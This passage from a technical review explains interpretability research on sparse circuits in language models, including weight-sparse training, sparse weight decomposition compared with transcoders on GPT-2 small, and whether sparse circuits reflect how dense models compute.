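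Gao and colleagues had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. An even bigger obstacle is that their models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar capability. Graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights prevent this. Gao and colleagues think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones, so this is not a practical way to make frontier models interpretable.

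### Sparse parts from an existing model

*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, August 2026) proposes getting sparse connections from an existing model. Sparse weight decomposition (SWD) approximates a weight matrix $W$ by a product of two sparse matrices, $W \approx AB$. Each column of $A$ and the matching row of $B$ form a unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. The method fits $A$ and $B$ in turn, with a limit on their number of nonzero weights, so that the product gives nearly the same outputs as $W$ on a sample of real activations.

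Yan and colleagues first replaced one MLP matrix in the ninth layer of GPT-2 small. They compared SWD with transcoders and with a variant of VPD, which splits a matrix into simple components and learns to predict which ones each input needs. They matched the methods so that, before any pruning, the replacements' language-modelling losses differed by no more than 0.001. The number of weights per unit in this table follows from the size of the matrix and SWD's limit:

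| Method | Units | Weights per unit | Text used, in tokens | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWD | 768 | 1,536 on average | 16,384 | 0.0009 |
| Transcoder, narrow | 3,072 | up to 3,840 | 2.05 million | 0.0005 |
| Transcoder, wide | 12,288 | up to 3,840 | 2.05 million | 0.0010 |
| VPD variant | 3,072 | up to 3,840 | 4.19 million | 0.0009 |

They then ranked each method's units by estimated effect on a task and measured how many edges (nonzero weights) a circuit needed. On all four tasks, SWD's circuits needed substantially fewer edges, both to preserve the model's performance and to damage it when ablated. The same was true for single matrices in larger models, up to the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5.

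The saving in data is impressive, but the saving in edges comes partly from SWD's smaller units. A fully connected transcoder feature has 2.5 times as many weights as an SWD unit, so the SWD circuit would have fewer edges even if both circuits had the same number of units. All 768 SWD units together have about 1.18 million edges, fewer than 310 of these transcoder features have. Yan and colleagues also report that SWD needs fewer units, which is better evidence that the units suit the tasks, though SWD also has fewer units in total.

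Their measure of preserved performance is also lenient for a single matrix. It divides the circuit's logit difference by the unpruned replacement's and, unlike MIB, doesn't subtract the score of an empty circuit. If GPT-2 small still produces 95% of the unpruned replacement's logit difference with this matrix's output held at its average, a circuit with no units scores 0.95.

Replacing all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small is a harder test because the errors accumulate. The loss was 3.90 before Yan and colleagues fine-tuned the nonzero weights and 3.44 afterward. They also trained a sparse model from scratch with almost the same number of nonzero weights, about 26.8 million, and it reached a loss of 3.45. SWD used 20.6 million tokens and the sparse model used 2.9 billion, but the SWD figure excludes the text OpenAI used to train GPT-2.

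The two models' circuits had similar sizes on Greater-Than and gendered pronouns. On IOI and the Python documentation task, SWD's circuits passed the ablation test, but ablating the sparse model's circuits did almost no damage. The comparison disadvantages the sparse model because its circuits could include only MLP channels, whereas SWD also provides units in the attention layers, and IOI relies heavily on attention heads. The sparse model also kept nearly a third of its weights, far more than the one in a thousand kept in Gao and colleagues' sparsest models, so its circuits are weak evidence of what stronger sparsity would achieve.

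### Whether sparse circuits describe ordinary models

A small circuit in a model trained to have few connections might not show how an ordinary one works, since this training could favour a different algorithm. Gao and colleagues tried to link the two kinds of model with *bridges*, small networks that translate between a dense model's activations and a sparse model's before each attention or MLP layer. They trained the bridges and the sparse model together. The sparse model had to predict text, its activations had to match the translated ones, and switching from one model to the other partway through had to leave the dense model's predictions almost unchanged.

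They then changed a channel in the sparse model that records whether a string began with a single or double quotation mark, and used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A second experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect in the expected direction.

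These results show that the dense model's activations contain a direction that affects the choice of quotation mark, but not that the dense model computes it in the same way as the sparse model or with as few connections. Both examples come from one four-layer dense model, and Gao and colleagues picked the channels by hand.

A failure predicted from a sparse circuit provides some evidence that doesn't depend on bridges. Gao and colleagues found that the long lists that cause errors in their bracket-counting model also cause errors in dense models of similar capability, which had no special training. The dense models could be using a different algorithm with the same weakness, but the sparse circuit did lead to a correct prediction about them.

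Sheng and Fu got less encouraging results when they extracted circuits from a dense model and from one with 75% of its weights at zero, both trained on the same proofs. The circuits shared few groups of connections, in some cases hardly more than expected by chance. Their overlap in attention heads was high mainly because many heads had equal scores, and a fixed tie-breaking rule tended to pick the same ones in both models. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, this overlap fell sharply.

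Low overlap doesn't prove that the algorithms differ, because two models can carry out the same steps in different heads. But it does mean that researchers can't use a sparse model's circuit to locate the corresponding circuit in a dense model. The sparse circuit is more useful as a hypothesis about the steps involved, which researchers can test by intervening on the dense model. Even if the hypothesis is right, they can't infer the dense circuit's size from the sparse circuit's edge count. For example, one sparse model closes a quotation mark in two steps using 9 edges, but the same steps could involve thousands of weights in a dense model.
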